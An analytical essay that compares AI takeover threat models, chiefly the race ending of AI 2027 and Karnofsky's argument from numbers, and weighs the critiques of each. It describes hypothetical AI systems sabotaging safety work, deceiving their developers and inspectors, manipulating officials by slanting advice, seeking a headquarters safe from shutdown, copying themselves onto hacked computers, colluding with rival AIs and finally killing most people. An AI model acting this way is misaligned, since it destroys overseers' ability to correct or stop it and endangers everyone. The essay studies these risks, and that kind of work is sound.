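In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. By September 2027 its newest model, Agent-4, has goals of its own, and researchers find signs that it is sabotaging safety work. A committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using it, largely because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

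By December, cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress have access to Agent-5, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours every day. *AI 2027* says Agent-5 could plausibly launch "an overt coup right now". It doesn't, because people could probably still switch it off. Instead, it works through the existing political system by slanting its advice and trading favours.

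In 2028 Agent-5 convinces American commanders that they need its weapons to resist China, while the Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about America. Both governments set up special economic zones where AI directs factory construction and human workers follow its instructions through phones and glasses. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a joint successor, which is supposed to serve everyone but actually serves a bargain between the two AIs. In mid-2030 the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

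Agent-5 gets its foothold because people install it. It doesn't need anyone to expect it to win, because nobody knows there is a contest. Commanders instead fear losing to China without it. It gains obedience through delegation, as officials nearly always accept its recommendations and robots later take over much of the work.

The public accepts Agent-5 as an adviser and manager, though never as a ruler. In July 2027, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain, but new medicines, generous payments to people who lose their jobs, and Agent-5's charm win most of them over. The AI uses the existing state for about two and a half years while it builds a second economy beside it. That economy could double in about a year on its own but grows faster by trading with people, so the AI has a reason to keep cooperating for a long time.

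*AI 2027* deliberately avoids giving Agent-5 the power to talk anyone into anything. It maintains that the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is believable for the first few months, when officials already want to think the AI is safe and fear falling behind China, but less so for the whole period, in which the AI also has to keep its secret from inspectors, rival governments and anyone who still distrusts it.

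The most important assumption is that nobody learns the truth and acts on it while people can still win. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, challenges this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objects that the leading AI's capabilities grow rapidly in the AI 2027 scenario while everyone else's hardly improve. By the time of a takeover attempt, people with advanced AI of their own might have much better defences. He adds that his arguments become stronger if AI progress takes longer than the scenario allows.

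A commenter on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong copy of the essay, answers that the world could perhaps tolerate misaligned AIs as long as the most powerful ones were aligned. In the race ending, the most powerful AIs are misaligned. China's best AI recognises what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with it, so the systems people would use to build their defences are working against them. Buterin's objection therefore works if at least one leading AI is honest and people listen to it, and is much weaker otherwise.

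Other critics find the race ending the more convincing of the scenario's two endings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) calls it the only realistic path presented, and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the ending where people slow down and keep control.

### What its authors have revised

Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a firm date. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note explaining that 2027 had been the authors' most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Their estimates have since moved in both directions. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

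In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) compared the scenario with events in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and estimated that AI is progressing 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the coding milestone would arrive in mid-2027. They also changed their model to include the time developers need to retrain an AI with new methods, which makes a very sudden leap to superintelligence less likely. This revision affects the scenario's weakest point, because a slower leap would give people more time to notice a plot.

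Lifland and colleagues concede two errors that affect the scenario's politics. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI companies into one national project in mid-2026, and they think they would have heard by now if this had happened. Their largest error was about public attention to AI, which has not risen at all in the survey they chose to measure it, though they suspect the survey was a poor measure. The Chinese project matters because fear of China keeps the committee, the president and the army from slowing down. Without the project, American officials might find it easier to switch off a suspect model, or they might fear China just as much.

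*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the underlying argument. It recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040; without the deal, in its new scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. In a July interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo said that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on people. The measurements of coding speed are relevant to when a system like Agent-5 might exist, but they are almost no help in judging whether generals would trust it.

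### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

The older *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) argues that even AIs no more capable than skilled humans could kill, enslave or contain everyone, because there would be so many of them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, takes his figures from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that training the first AI able to do any remote worker's job takes 10³⁰ operations, and that running it takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that trained it could then run it for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or one year for each of 300 million copies. That many copies would be over a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, so their numbers might soon reach billions.

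Karnofsky accepts that people could unplug the servers, so he expects the AIs to look for an "AI headquarters", a property where they can run computers and factories safe from shutdown. They might get one by recruiting people to rent it for them, by deceiving the company that runs them, or by making a deal with a government. From there they could build up weapons until attacking them looked too dangerous. He thinks keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger, because a single escaped AI could copy itself onto any computers it managed to hack or rent.

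These AIs would have jobs throughout the economy, but in Karnofsky's scenario they would not need to control a critical part of the state because the headquarters serves that purpose. They would play the same coordination game that soldiers play in a coup. The AIs, rather than undecided soldiers, would have to expect victory, because Karnofsky imagines them avoiding isolated, doomed attacks until they see a chance to win together.

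AIs and robots, with a few human helpers, replace the officials and soldiers whose obedience a coup leader needs. The AIs need acceptance only until their headquarters can defend itself, and until then it helps them if outsiders cannot tell how serious the threat is. They don't rule the state, but they need it to function for some time, because renting servers, buying land and moving money require courts, banks and an electricity grid that other people keep running.

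Later estimates of the number of AI copies vary widely. Davidson and colleagues think AI companies could run millions or billions of human-level copies by 2030. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, equivalent to some 15 million people, a twentieth of Karnofsky's figure. They speed up the company's research only about fiftyfold, because they have to share a limited supply of computing power for experiments. An army of AIs would face similar shortages of factories, vehicles and robots, so a head count probably overstates what it could do at first.

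The essay's argument depends most on the AIs acting together. Karnofsky explicitly asks the reader to suppose that AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reasons for later essays. The assumption matters because if two-thirds of the 300 million copies sided with people, people would have the larger army.

Writers have since tried to fill this gap. Finnveden argues that only a handful of models would have to agree. The AI Futures Project describes how two rival AIs might reach a bargain that neither could safely break. They would jointly design a new AI bound to carry out the agreement, and let it gradually replace them both. If one side backed out when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight the new AI in that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as the whole of its opponent's. The project admits that nobody can design such an AI today, and that either side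 might hide some computers.

AIs might also compete instead of agreeing with one another. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026) begins with a four-way race in early 2027 and follows several superhuman AIs as they compete. This competition would not necessarily save people, who might be caught in the middle, but Karnofsky could no longer count all the AIs on one side.

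### The scenarios side by side

The table uses the three possible answers to each condition: the AI (or the plotters) meets it, replaces it, or doesn't need it.

| | Officers hack the adviser | The adviser acts for itself | Race ending | Argument from numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothold inside the state | Meet it through rank and clearances | Meets it, since officers already use it | Meets it, since governments install it | Replace it with a headquarters of their own |
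| Expectation of victory | Meet it through false advice | Meets it only with generals to name as leaders | Doesn't need it while nobody knows of a contest | Don't need it among soldiers, only among AIs |
| Continued obedience | Meet it | Staff obey the generals | Meets it by delegation, then replaces people with robots | Replace it with AIs and robots |
| Acceptance | Unknown | The generals need it | Meets it as an adviser, and later doesn't need it | Don't need it once the headquarters is safe |
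| Working state | Inherit it | The generals inherit it | Uses it, then replaces it | Use it, then replace it |
| Who rules afterwards | Officers | Officers, perhaps dependent on the AI | AI | AIs |
| Time needed | Perhaps hours | Perhaps hours for the coup, much longer for control | About two and a half years | Not specified |
| Heaviest assumption | Officers trust the adviser for a few hours | The generals stay dependent on it | Nobody learns the truth and acts in time | The AIs act together |

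### Where the comparison goes wrong

The officers can take a country within hours because they leave nearly all of it as it was. It is a mistake to cite the speed of coups as evidence that an AI could be equally fast while also claiming that robots would let it ignore soldiers and officials. Someone has to build the robots first, and the time that takes is part of the takeover. The race ending avoids this mistake by allowing years for the factories. In his comparison with revolutions, Karnofsky correctly points out that people can start fighting quite quickly, but a civil war that breaks out in a day may last for years.

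Takeovers also look faster than they are when people start timing them too late. Most of the deaths in AI 2027's race ending happen within hours, but only after Agent-5 has spent about 30 months advising governments and building an economy. If people had a 3% chance each month of discovering the plot and stopping it, the plot would have a 40% chance of surviving 30 months (0.97³⁰), compared with 99.9% for a single day. AI 2027 does not treat the risk as constant, because it suggests that people probably lose their last real chance around the end of 2027. That still leaves up to two months in which people could stop Agent-5, just after they have caught its predecessor misbehaving.

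Coups have hidden preparations too. The CIA spent almost three weeks persuading the Shah before the first attempt in Iran. Plotters prepare mainly by winning over a few people, but the AI in the race ending has to help build an industry, which it can do only because two governments approve.

A third mistake is to use a coup led by humans as evidence of what an AI could do alone. The Forethought team wrote that their coup scenarios apply to AI takeover largely unchanged, and the hacked adviser is a good test of that claim. An AI acting for itself could send the same false message, but the march on the government buildings and the interim government don't transfer to that case, because troops have to recognise whoever gives the orders. Anyone who cites the story as a route to AI takeover has to add generals who stay under the AI's control, or machines that make generals unnecessary, and show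 that this is plausible.
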